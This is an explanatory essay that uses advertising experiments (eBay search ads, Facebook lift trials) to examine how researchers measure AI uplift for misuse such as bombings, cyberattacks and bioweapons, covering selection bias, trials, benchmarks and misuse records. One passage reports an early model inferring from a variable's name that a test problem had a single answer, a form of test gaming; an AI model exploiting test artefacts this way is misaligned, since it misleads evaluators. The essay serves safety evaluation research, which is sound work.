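# What advertising experiments teach about measuring how much AI helps people do harm

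## The shared question: what would have happened anyway?

Incrementality is an advertising term for the part of an outcome that an intervention caused. A firm wants to know how many of its sales came from its ads and how many would have happened anyway. Researchers who study AI misuse similarly ask how much further a person gets with an AI system, for instance when planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, than the same person would get with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. They call this gain *uplift*.

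The two literatures have developed mostly separately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) borrows from software engineering, economics, the health sciences and psychology for its 33 guidelines on trials of AI's effect on people, and its glossary treats marketing's use of "uplift" as unrelated. The parallel is therefore an inference, based on logic that both fields use and a mistake that is easy to make in either.

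The advertising version of the mistake is better documented. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, by Lewis, Rao and Reiley, gives an example from experiments at eBay. A person who types "ebay shoes" into a search engine is very likely to buy shoes on eBay however much eBay advertises. If an eBay ad appears above the ordinary results and the shopper clicks it and buys, the firm's records show a click followed by a sale. Crediting the sale to the ad because the ad came first is called *attribution*, and the industry has elaborate rules for it. One rule cited in the paper gives 40% of the credit to the first ad a buyer saw, 40% to the last, and splits the remaining 20% among the ads in between. These shares always add up to the whole sale, so the rule doesn't allow for the possibility that the shopper would have bought without seeing an ad.

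A misuse case from January 2025 has the same gap. Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces master sergeant, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, he had asked ChatGPT about quantities of explosive and where to buy fireworks. The sheriff called the use of AI a "game changer". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that the answers contained only information already public on the internet. Fortune (2025) also said the information was publicly available, and noted that police had so far described Livelsberger's questions but not ChatGPT's answers.

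If a search engine would have served Livelsberger as well, the chatbot changed little except perhaps the time it took, but nobody has shown that it would have. The sheriff credited the tool with the attack because it was present. OpenAI's reply is also inadequate, because a fact can be public without a particular person finding it, understanding it and trusting it. Both statements depend on how the planning would have gone without ChatGPT, which the public record doesn't show. Adding more cases doesn't solve this problem by itself. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. That is good evidence that plotters use these tools, but it doesn't show what the tools changed.

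### Potential outcomes and selection bias

Suppose a person tries to break into a computer system, and the outcome is whether the attempt succeeds. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome if the person uses the chatbot and Y(0) for the outcome if the same person, at the same time, does not. These are the *potential outcomes*, and the effect of the chatbot on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). For an ad, Y(1) is what the shopper does after seeing it and Y(0) is what the same shopper does without seeing it. Nobody can ever observe both outcomes for one individual. *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* (2017) calls this by its usual name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

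The natural way round this is to compare people who used the thing with people who did not. Lewis and colleagues quote the president of comScore, a supplier of advertising data, calling the job "straightforward" in 2008: find out who saw the ad, then compare their purchases with everyone else's. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, shows exactly what that comparison delivers. Write E[ ] for an average and the bar for "among". The comparison is

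E[Y(1) | user] − E[Y(0) | non-user].

Now add and subtract E[Y(0) | user], the average result the users would have had without the tool. The comparison splits into two parts:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | user] + ( E[Y(0) | user] − E[Y(0) | non-user] ).

The first part is the effect on the users, which is what we want to measure. The bracket is *selection bias*, the difference that would have existed between the two groups even if no one had used the tool.

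An example with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. Suppose 1,000 people each try to break into a computer system, and 200 of them choose to use a chatbot while 800 do not. The table gives the number of successes in each group, including the two cells that no investigator could fill in.

| Invented example | 200 who choose the chatbot | 800 who do not | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes with the chatbot, Y(1) | 60 (30%) | 72 (9%), unobservable | 132 (13.2%) |
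| Successes without it, Y(0) | 48 (24%), unobservable | 40 (5%) | 88 (8.8%) |

Among chatbot users, 30% got in, compared with 5% of non-users. The users were keener and more skilled, and 24% of them would have got in without the chatbot. The chatbot therefore raised their success rate by 30 − 24 = 6 percentage points. An investigator who only compares the two groups would report that users succeed six times as often, a gap of 25 points, but 19 of those points (24 − 5) are selection bias.

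In advertising, this bias arises because advertisers target likely buyers and because people who spend more time online both see more ads and do more of everything else online, including buying. Lewis and colleagues call the second mechanism "activity bias". But the bias can also make ads look less effective than they are. In one retailer's campaign, they found that heavier web users, who saw the ads, bought less from the retailer than lighter users did, whether or not the retailer advertised. The same could happen with misuse. If the least able attackers are the ones who rely on chatbots, comparing users with non-users will make chatbots look less helpful than they are.

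### What random assignment changes

If the chatbot is assigned at random, who gets it doesn't depend on skill or motive, so on average the two groups would have done equally well without it. E[Y(0)] is then the same in both groups, the bracket in the formula is zero, and the difference between the groups is the effect. In the invented example, a trial that gives the chatbot to a random 500 of the 1,000 people and not to the rest should see about 66 successes with it and 44 without, or 13.2% and 8.8%. The difference of 4.4 percentage points is the true average effect over all 1,000 people.

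It is smaller than the 6 points among those who chose the chatbot for themselves, but both figures are right because they describe effects on different people. To measure the 6-point effect, a trial would have to recruit people who were going to use a chatbot anyway and randomly assign access among them. This matters for misuse studies because their volunteers are seldom much like the people one worries about. Ding explains that randomisation makes the result valid for the people in the study, but whether it holds for anyone else depends on how the participants came to be in it.

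The group that goes without the ad or the AI is called the *holdout* in advertising and usually the control group in trials. Its members still get an alternative. In Facebook's experiments, a person in the holdout sees the ad that came second in the auction for that space, which is what they would have seen if the advertiser had not taken part (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022, *Close Enough?*). Researchers running a misuse trial have to choose what the control group uses instead of the AI, commonly a search engine.

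Some people who are given the tool never use it. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the difference between the groups as assigned, regardless of who used the tool. If only half of the 500 opened the chatbot, and those who did were typical of the rest, the trial would show 11% against 8.8%, an intention-to-treat effect of 2.2 points. Dividing by the share who used it gives the original 4.4 points. Gordon and colleagues explain that Facebook makes the same correction, because in the median experiment 23% of the people assigned to see an ad never did. The correction is valid only if assignment affects results solely through use of the tool.

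The opposite problem is *contamination*, which happens when members of the control group use the tool being withheld from them. If a quarter of the 500 controls used the chatbot, their success rate would rise to 9.9% and the measured effect would shrink to 3.3 points. Platforms can withhold an ad fairly easily because they decide what appears on the screen, but keeping people away from AI is harder now that search engines have it built in.

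Advertisers sometimes randomise whole regions instead of individuals, showing the ads in some cities and not in others. They call this a *geo experiment*. Any experiment can miss a real effect. Its *power* is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and this depends heavily on how many people take part.

Even a randomised trial measures only the effect on the outcome the researchers recorded, which is often a *proxy outcome*, something easy to measure that stands in for what matters. Advertisers count clicks because sales are hard to trace. Misuse researchers mark written plans or set harmless tasks because, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, they cannot ethically have people do the harmful task itself.

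### Absolute and relative uplift

The same trial result can sound large or small depending on whether it is reported as a difference or a ratio. *Absolute uplift* is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it, in percentage points. *Relative uplift* is the first rate divided by the second, which gives the *risk ratio*. In the invented trial these are 4.4 points and 1.5. Advertisers use a different relative measure, *lift*, which is the incremental outcome as a percentage of what they would have expected without the ads. A risk ratio of 1.5 is a lift of 50%, and a risk ratio of 3 is a lift of 200%.

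What a ratio means depends on the *base rate*, the success rate in the control group. Tripling a base rate of 1% adds two successes per 100 people who try, while tripling a base rate of 20% adds 40. A base rate above a third cannot triple, so a very helpful tool may show a modest ratio simply because people were already good at the task. A small absolute gain can still matter when each success is very harmful, so two more successes per 100 people would be trivial for a shoe advertiser but terrible if each one were an epidemic.

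Vaccaro and colleagues nonetheless make the ratio their main measure, dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people alone. They like it because it has no units, so it can be compared across tasks, whether performance is measured as a percentage of correct answers or a quality score. This seems to overstate how comparable the results are. Doubling the score of a written plan need not double the chance that the plan works, and two studies with a ratio of 2 may have found quite different things. When the people working alone have no ability at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the AI has given someone a new capability. That is sensible if the true base rate is zero, but a study observes only a sample. If none of 20 controls succeeds, the true rate could still be above 10%. Reporting both success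 rates, with the number of people in each group, avoids most of these problems.

### One word, several meanings

Organisations also use "uplift" to mean different things. Gipiškis and colleagues compared how four of them use it. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, uses the term for help that bad actors could get with harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic has a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gives no definition that researchers could use to measure uplift. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has used it for improvement from one version of a model to the next, which need not involve a person. Gipiškis and colleagues prefer "treatment effect", because "uplift" implies that the AI helped, when it may have no effect or hinder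 people.

Marketers also use the word "uplift". In marketing, uplift modelling uses data, typically from an experiment, to predict which customers will respond to an offer, so that the firm can send it only to them. Gipiškis and colleagues are right that this is a different task from estimating an average, but "unrelated" is too strong, because both tasks concern the difference between Y(1) and Y(0). Researchers could ask a similar question about misuse, namely which kinds of people a model helps most.

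*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, measures uplift against public tools alone. It defines uplift as "material" when it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It also separates "generative" uplift, where a person writes an attack plan with the model from the start, from "revisionist" uplift, where a person uses the model to improve an existing plan. For generative uplift, the study compares people with the model against people without it. For revisionist uplift, it compares the same people's plans on the first day, without the model, and on the second, with it. No group came back for a second day without the model, so Y(0) for that day, in the notation above, is missing, and the revisionist figure includes whatever people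 would have gained from another day's work.

Tech Against Terrorism's use of the term "uplift" is among the loosest. In 2026 it published a test of 27 AI models and reported that about a third of their responses gave a would-be attacker "usable uplift". The phrase describes the quality of an answer, and no one in such a test tries the task with or without that answer. This difference matters in practice. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, plans written with the model sometimes received ratings equal to an expert's instruction, but the researchers could confirm material uplift only for radiological weapons. From here on, uplift means the increase in what people can do with AI access compared with a stated alternative.

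Researchers disagree about how best to measure that quantity. Some, including Gipiškis and Vaccaro, want randomised trials because only these remove selection bias by design. Others rely on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for a model), expert judgement and records of actual misuse, which can keep pace with new models, whereas a trial takes months. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", and that researchers should instead describe how AI changes what people do.

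## The case for randomised trials: how far advertising estimates were wrong

The case for randomised trials rests on evidence as well as on the mathematics of selection bias. Advertising researchers have repeatedly measured an effect with a randomised trial, then set the control group aside and estimated the same effect with the methods firms normally use. If the trial is sound, the difference between the two estimates is the error in the usual method, and it has often been many times larger than the effect itself.

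### Activity bias

In 2011 Lewis, Rao and Reiley studied whether a display ad made people search for keywords related to the advertised brand. According to *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014), the ad raised the number of people searching by 5.4% in the experiment. Estimates from a regression that did not use the experiment ranged from 871% to 1,198%.

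The error came from activity bias. Heavier web users were more likely to see the ad, and the regression counted their ordinary browsing as an effect of it. This bias arises even if the advertiser doesn't target particular people. The size of the error may be unusual, though, because the campaign reached 95% of US traffic and Lewis, Rao and Reiley had to look abroad for similar people who had not seen the ad.

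Something like activity bias probably affects evidence about misuse too. A person far into a plot is likely to use search engines, forums, manuals and chatbots more than someone who gave up after one evening. Chatbot use would then correlate with progress even if the chatbot contributed nothing.

### eBay stops its search ads

Blake and colleagues worked in eBay's research labs, and eBay was willing to stop advertising to measure the effect. In March 2012 it stopped buying ads on searches containing its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN, but kept buying them on Google. Clicks from MSN to eBay were 5.6% lower afterwards. Shopping varies with the season, however, and when Blake and colleagues used traffic from the other search engines to adjust for this, the loss was only about 0.5%. The simple before-and-after comparison had therefore overstated the effect of the ads roughly tenfold. Nearly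 everyone who would have clicked the ad clicked the free link below it instead, and the lost clicks came to about 1.5% of those eBay had been paying for.

People who type "ebay" into a search engine are an extreme case, since they already know where they want to go. The main experiment therefore covered eBay's other keywords, more than 100 million of them, such as "cell phone" and "used gibson les paul". It was a geo experiment, in which eBay stopped these ads for 60 days in 68 of the 210 US media markets, covering about 30% of its US traffic. Blake and colleagues chose the markets only partly at random. They drew candidates at random, then used an algorithm to divide them into two groups whose sales had moved together in the past.

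In the markets without ads, the sales that eBay attributed to ads fell by over 72%, but total sales barely changed. Blake and colleagues estimated that the ads had added 0.66% to sales, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

They then worked out what eBay would have concluded without the experiment. A simple regression of revenue on ad spending implied a return of over 4,100%. Controlling for region and date lowered the estimate, but it was still over 1,400% (the paper's table of returns lists 1,632%). The experimental estimate was −63%, with a 95% interval from −124% to −3%.

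eBay's US revenue was about $2,881 million a year, and an outside estimate put its spending on paid search at $51 million. The experiment's estimate of a 0.66% increase in sales is worth about $19 million in revenue, so eBay got back 37 cents for each dollar it spent, a return of −63%. To break even, the ads would have had to raise sales by about 1.8%, which the experiment only just ruled out. The −63% depends on the outside estimate of spending, because eBay kept the real figures private. If eBay had spent half as much, the return would have been about −26%. But halving the spending would also roughly double the regression estimates, so it wouldn't bring the two methods' results any closer.

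The controls failed because search engines charge for each click, whereas a newspaper charges the same for an ad however readers respond. An advertiser's spending on search ads therefore rises on days and in places where more people want to buy. Controls for region and date remove stable differences between places and changes over time that affect the whole country, but they can't remove a local rise in demand that increases both spending and sales.

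The ads did bring in new users and increase purchases by people who had bought only one or two things from eBay in the previous year. People who had bought three or more things showed no significant response. Most of eBay's spending went on clicks by frequent buyers, who knew the site well and would have bought anyway. Blake and colleagues conclude that search ads work by telling people something they don't know.

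If AI misuse follows the same pattern, a chatbot may help its heaviest users least, and the average effect could be small even if the effect on people who know little is large. This is an inference from shopping behaviour, but it gives trial designers a reason to record what participants already know.

Blake and colleagues measured only short-term returns. They expect their results to hold for other famous brands, but perhaps not for small, little-known firms. They point out that the firms selling ads and the consultants measuring them benefit when advertisers spend more. In March 2013, Google's help pages advised advertisers to calculate their return from the sales made through their ads, minus the cost of the ads. This calculation assumes that none of those sales would have happened without the ads.

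### Fifteen trials at Facebook

eBay's regressions were fairly crude, since they used regional totals instead of data on individuals. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, looked at whether good individual data would solve the problem. They took 15 large US trials that advertisers had run on Facebook in 2015. To imitate an advertiser with no trial, they discarded the control group and compared people in the test group who had seen the ad with people in the test group who had not. They then adjusted for differences in age, gender, Facebook activity, neighbourhood and much else.

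People who see a Facebook ad differ from those who don't, partly because of activity bias, since a person has to visit Facebook to see the ad. Facebook's delivery system also learns during a campaign which people tend to buy and shows them the ad more often. Rival advertisers outbid the campaign for some people, which also changes who sees the ad.

In one trial, with 25.5 million users, a retailer's ad raised purchases by 73% among those who saw it. Simply comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't gave an estimate of 316%. Matching people on age and gender reduced the estimate to 222%, and the best method, using all the data, gave 74%. An analyst who had seen only this campaign might have decided that trials were unnecessary.

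The other campaigns would have changed the analyst's mind. In one, the true lift was 2.4%, but the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of the test group had seen that ad, which probably let the delivery system be very selective in picking out likely buyers. In another, the true lift was also 2.4%, but most methods implied that the ad had reduced purchases. In seven of the 14 trials that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. No single method was reliably the best, and without the trial an advertiser couldn't have known how far off its estimates were, or in which direction.

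### How matching and double machine learning work

Gordon and colleagues later tried again in *Close Enough?*, using 663 trials, far more data and a newer statistical method.

In *matching*, the analyst rebuilds the missing control group out of people who happened not to see the ad. What they did stands in for what similar people who saw the ad would have done without it. With thousands of recorded features no two people are identical, so the analyst reduces the features, X, to one number called the *propensity score*:

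e(X) = Pr(person sees the ad | X).

Gordon and colleagues divided people into 100 bands by this score. Within each band they subtracted the purchase rate of people who had not seen the ad from the rate of those who had. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more people who had seen the ad.

The invented break-in example illustrates the method. In it, 60 of the 200 people who chose the chatbot succeeded, compared with 40 of the 800 who did not choose it. Suppose an investigator also knows which people are skilled.

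| Invented example | Chose the chatbot | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 54 of 120 succeeded (45%) | 40 of 100 succeeded (40%) |
| Unskilled | 6 of 80 succeeded (7.5%) | 0 of 700 succeeded (0%) |

The propensity score is 55% for skilled people (120 of 220) and 10% for unskilled people (80 of 780). Among skilled people, chatbot users did 5 points better than non-users, and among unskilled people they did 7.5 points better. Averaging these gaps, weighted by the number of chatbot users in each group (120 and 80), gives 6 points, which is the true effect on users. The raw gap was 25 points. But this works only if skill accounts for all of the selection bias. If the skilled people who chose the chatbot were also keener than those who did not, and nobody recorded keenness, part of the 5-point gap would still be selection bias.

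*Double machine learning* combines two predictive models. One predicts the propensity score. The other, written g, predicts whether a person buys, given their features and whether they saw the ad. If N people saw the ad, the estimated effect on them is

(1/N) × [ Σ over people who saw it (Y − g(0, X)) − Σ over people who did not ( e(X) / (1 − e(X)) ) × (Y − g(0, X)) ].

The first sum compares what each person did after seeing the ad with what the model predicted they would have done without it. The second sum corrects those predictions using the model's errors for people who didn't see the ad, with most weight on those who had looked likely to see it. The analyst trains the models on some of the people and applies them to others, because a model that has memorised its training cases would look more accurate than it is.

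Double machine learning is more sophisticated than matching, but it needs the same assumption: among people with the same recorded features, chance decides who sees the ad. Chance does play some part, since one of two similar people may miss the ad only because they were hiking without a phone signal or stopped scrolling just before it appeared. Both methods work if, after adjusting for the recorded features, this kind of luck explains all the remaining differences in who sees the ad.

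### 663 trials and 5,000 features

The 663 trials began between November 2019 and March 2020, each with at least a million people in the test group. Gordon and colleagues had over 5,000 features for each user, including age, interests, recent activity and past dealings with the advertiser. They also had Facebook's estimate of how likely each user was to do what the advertiser wanted. They believed few advertisers or measurement firms could get data as good.

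Advertisers sort outcomes into a funnel by how near they are to a sale. Viewing a page is in the upper funnel, adding an item to an online basket is in the middle, and buying is at the bottom. Across 1,673 outcomes, the median lifts were as follows.

| Median lift | Upper funnel | Middle funnel | Lower funnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 29% | 18% | 5% |
| Double machine learning | 83% | 58% | 24% |
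| Matching | 173% | 176% | 64% |

The ratio of two medians can differ from the median of the individual campaigns' ratios, so the table's lower-funnel medians, 5% for the true lift and 24% for the estimate, don't show that double machine learning typically overstated the effect about fivefold. Suppose three campaigns had true lifts of 2%, 5% and 40%, and estimates of 30%, 3% and 24% respectively. The medians would still be 5% and 24%, but the estimate would be too low in two of the three campaigns.

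Gordon and colleagues therefore calculated the error for each outcome separately. With double machine learning, the median gap between the estimated lift and the experimental lift was 115 percentage points in the upper funnel, 103 in the middle and 57 in the lower. That last gap is much larger than the 19 points between the medians in the table. The difference from the trial was statistically significant for about three quarters of the outcomes. Double machine learning removed at least half of the raw comparison's error for more than half of the outcomes, but it increased the error for roughly one in five or six.

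Gordon and colleagues blame the errors more on the data than on the models. Each time someone opens Facebook, an auction decides which ads appear, and the result depends on who else is bidding, how much of its budget the advertiser has left and Facebook's latest prediction about that person. Most of the 5,000 features describe the person shortly before the campaign began, so they leave out what happened in the auctions. Two people can look identical in the data even though the auction system treated them differently for reasons related to how likely they were to buy.

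A second reason is that ads have such small effects. In the lower funnel, the median ad led to about two extra conversions, such as purchases, per 10,000 people who saw it. If those people would have made two more conversions per 10,000 than the comparison group even without the ad, the estimate would be double the true effect. Lewis and Rao have argued that such small effects are hard to detect even in trials.

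This second reason limits what the advertising results can show about AI. A chatbot might have a much larger effect than an ad does. If it raised the success rate on some task from 10% to 50%, a selection bias of two or three percentage points would hardly matter. So the advertising studies are good evidence that adjustment can fail even with excellent data, but not of how large the error would be in a study of misuse.

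People also don't come to use a chatbot the way they come to see a Facebook ad, because no auction selects those most likely to succeed. The eBay case seems closer, because people there selected themselves by what they already meant to do. Someone who asks a chatbot about explosives has usually formed some intention first. Investigators will seldom have a good measure of how strong that intention was, and they certainly won't have 5,000 features for everyone who might have tried.

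### Where the adjusted estimates did better

Critics of trials can find some support in the same studies. In the 663 trials, both methods made smaller errors when campaigns were aimed at new customers rather than people who had already dealt with the advertiser, and when few people in the control group took the action the advertiser wanted. Gordon and colleagues explain that if nobody would buy without the ad, there is no selection bias to remove. Even in these settings, both methods still had large average errors.

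The argument about control groups applies directly to misuse. If nobody can do a task without AI, Y(0) is zero for users and non-users alike, and every success is due to the AI. A trial would then add little, but someone would first have to show that the success rate without AI is zero.

Better records might also help. Tunuguntla (2021), cited by Gordon and colleagues, ran his own ad-bidding system, kept the details of each auction, and came close to the result of a randomised trial. Gordon and colleagues doubt that large platforms will do the same, because Facebook alone probably runs billions of auctions a day and storing all the data would be very expensive. AI developers have an advantage here because they can keep whole conversations, but a conversation doesn't show what the person would have found elsewhere.

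The trials may also be unrepresentative. Every advertiser in the sample had chosen to run an experiment, and Gordon and colleagues warn that such advertisers probably differ from those who don't. The study also included only large campaigns with at least 5,000 conversions in the test group. The errors might be smaller or larger in other campaigns. Moakler, one of the three authors, was an employee and shareholder of Facebook's parent company, Meta, and the other two worked for Facebook part-time to get access to the data. It isn't obvious which way these ties would bias the findings. Evidence that advertisers overestimate its ads could hurt Facebook's business, but Facebook also offers the trials that the paper recommends.

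### Predicting the result of a trial

Advertisers can't run a trial for every campaign, so recent work uses the trials they have run to correct cheaper measures. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023, revised April 2026), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer train a model on past trials, with each trial as one example. They train it to predict the extra conversions per dollar that each trial found, using facts about the campaign that are available without a control group, such as its budget, how many people saw the ad and how many bought.

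One of those facts is an ad's number of *last-click conversions*, the sales in which the buyer's most recent ad click was on that ad and came within, say, the previous seven days. Crediting the ad with those sales is the kind of attribution that misled eBay. Taken at face value, this number accounted for only 19% of the variation in true effects across 2,226 results from Meta's trials. The full prediction model accounted for 88%. A version without last-click conversions accounted for 46%, and adding the seven-day count raised this to 85%. Last-click conversions were a biased measure of what the ads had caused, but they rose and fell with it, so the model could use the trial results to correct the bias. The 88% may be slightly too high, because some of the inputs and the trial results came from the same users, though Gordon and colleagues expect little distortion with samples this large.

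Better predictions do not always change decisions. When an advertiser only has to judge whether a campaign cleared some target, the model's answer differed from the trial's for 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for last-click conversions. An advertiser using the crude last-click measure would therefore have made the right decision most of the time, even though the estimates themselves can look absurd.

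Amazon already uses a version of this approach. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) explains that trials give unbiased but often imprecise estimates for whole campaigns, while models trained on ordinary data are precise but may be biased, so Amazon combines the two to divide credit among individual ads. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) proposes a simpler correction. Suppose a firm's records credit 100 sales to its ads, but an experiment finds that 40 of them would have happened anyway. The "cannibalization rate" is then 40%, and if the records credit 200 sales the next month, the firm counts 120. The method estimates how this rate varies, so a few experiments can correct reports for many channels and dates. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) proposes routinely withholding ads from a random part of every audience, so that trial results accumulate during normal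 business and a model can learn to predict effects for individuals.

All of these methods still need trials, and the prediction model needs a lot of them. It accounted for 37% of the variation when trained on 50 trial results and 72% when trained on 400. Its accuracy fell to 72% for advertisers it had not been trained on, and by 21 percentage points when it predicted one calendar year's results from another's, even though all the campaigns had started within four months of each other. Gordon and colleagues warn that last-click conversions may be much less informative for search ads, where people arrive already intending to buy.

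Researchers could do the same with AI by using trials to learn how well benchmark scores or expert ratings predict uplift. But misuse research has nowhere near 400 comparable trials, and new models arrive every few months, so a correction learned from one generation of models might not hold for the next. For now, a trial can show whether a score or rating was accurate for a particular model and task, but there are too few trials to tell how far to trust it for others.

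## The case for benchmarks, expert judgement and records of misuse

Researchers who rely on other kinds of evidence point out that trials are too slow to keep up with new models. OpenAI gave outside testers GPT-5.5 in April 2026, released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group in June and released GPT-6 Astra in September. A six-month trial that began with GPT-5.5 would have ended after two newer flagship models had come out. Benchmarks are much quicker. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran four sets of exam-style questions and a range of longer tasks in the one week it had access to GPT-5.5.

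Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, add that benchmarks are the only evaluations whose results are easy to compare across companies and over time. They think laboratory trials would give much stronger evidence of uplift. But because trials are expensive, they suggest running them perhaps every six months instead of for every model.

Experts can also assess worst cases that no ethical trial could test, such as someone building a pandemic virus. A virologist can ask a model about the hardest steps and judge its answers. Three scientists at SecureBio, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. They judged that it would probably give novices limited help, because it tended to withhold practical details. Experienced people might gain more, since it could help them spot obstacles and choose research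 directions.

Records of misuse come from people trials can't recruit. Trial volunteers haven't decided to hurt anyone, and they stop when the study ends, while a real offender may keep going for months. AI companies can read many such offenders' conversations.

Trials can't match these advantages. But each of these sources describes what a model can do, or what people did with it, and someone still has to work out what would have happened without the model.

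### The Virology Capabilities Test

Of the three biology benchmarks that AI companies used most in 2025, Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) the most informative about real risk. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. The final test has 322 questions and excludes the most hazardous material.

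SecureBio then gave virologists questions from their own specialities. They had internet access and averaged 22.1%.

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, on their own specialities | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 57.8% |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 57.8% was the highest score SecureBio had seen. That score leaves out any questions the model refused to answer, which can make a model look better or worse than it is. On a similar test of molecular biology, SecureBio found that Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over half the questions and beat every other model on the rest. Nobody knows how it would have done on the questions it refused. GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions, so refusals didn't affect its score of 52.0%.

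The experts scored low partly because of how the test works. The correct answer is whatever a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Models have learned from the writings of the whole field and are good at identifying it. A model could therefore beat every expert on the VCT without being a better virologist than any of them.

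Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. On that view, the VCT was most useful when models scored low. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the same for its successor, so the VCT can no longer provide much evidence that the leading models add little risk.

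Tests can also fail for odder reasons. OpenAI dropped a protein-binding test partly because some early versions of a model had inferred from a variable's name that each problem had only one right answer. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask companies to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and to explain how the humans' test differed from the model's. Following the standard would make scores easier to interpret, but they still wouldn't measure uplift.

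### Five naive estimates

GPT-6 Astra alone scored 57.8% on the VCT, and virologists alone scored 22.1%. Uplift would be the difference between virologists with the model and virologists with only the internet, so the gap of about 36 points doesn't measure it. A virologist using the model might score below 57.8% by overruling its correct answers, or above it by catching its mistakes. Treating the gap as uplift would be like treating a test audience's rating of an ad as a measure of extra sales.

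SecureBio's web-search filter partly supplies the missing comparison, because it removes questions that the internet alone could answer. But the remaining questions are the ones on which AI has most to add, so the score probably exaggerates how much AI would help over a whole project. The score could also understate that help, because a real user can ask follow-up questions for weeks and get help with planning or data analysis, which the VCT doesn't cover. Testing whether written advice helps someone at the bench requires laboratory trials.

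Another mistake is to count every attack that involved AI as an attack that AI caused. Last-click attribution makes the same mistake when it credits a sale to the last ad the buyer clicked. Suppose 800 of 1,000 attacks involved AI. If 90% of those 800 would have happened anyway, AI caused only 80 attacks, a tenth of the number counted. There would have been 920 attacks without AI, so AI increased the total by about 9%.

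The calculation depends on the 90%, which doesn't appear in any investigator's files. At 95%, AI would have caused 40 attacks, and at 80%, 160. Even a correct count would leave out any extra damage AI enabled in the other 720 attacks. The files also leave out people who would have attacked successfully without AI but failed because a chatbot gave them bad advice. If there were 30 of them, there would have been 950 attacks without AI, and AI's net effect would be 50 additional attacks.

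Comparing attacks before and after a model's release can mislead because attacks may change for other reasons. The simple comparison of eBay's clicks on MSN had the same problem, since most of the fall after eBay stopped its ads was seasonal. Measuring the model's effect requires an estimate of how many attacks would have happened in the later period if the company had not released it. If attacks rise from 100 to 130 a month after a release, but would have risen to 125 anyway because of a newly discovered security flaw, the model added 5 attacks a month, not 30. If a police operation would have cut attacks from 100 to 80 a month without the release, but they fell only to 95, the model added 15 a month even though attacks fell.

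Comparing heavy users of AI with light users risks activity bias, which made display ads look so effective. The comparison doesn't show how the heavy users would have done if they had used AI less. In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), who work on experiments at universities and firms such as Netflix and OpenAI, note that long sessions with a coding assistant could reflect either delight or frustration. The direction of the bias depends on which is more common. In the invented example below, heavy use raises a heavy user's chance of success by 10 percentage points in both rows.

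| Invented example | Heavy users, had they used AI lightly | Heavy users, actual | Light users, actual | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people use AI most | 40% | 50% | 20% | +30 points |
| Struggling people use AI most | 5% | 15% | 20% | −5 points |

If skilled people adopt AI first, the comparison makes its effect look three times as large as it is. If struggling people use it most, AI appears to make them do worse. An investigator who has only the two "actual" columns can't tell which row describes their case.

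The remaining method is to ask users whether AI helped, much as a shop might ask customers whether an ad persuaded them to buy. Users have to imagine how they would have managed without it. They may credit a chatbot with a fact they would have found in ten minutes, or forget an early suggestion that saved them weeks. An offender in custody may also have reasons to exaggerate or play down the chatbot's role. SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether they would be more productive with a model that matched them on VCT-style problems. Almost all expected large gains, but none of them was using such models at work.

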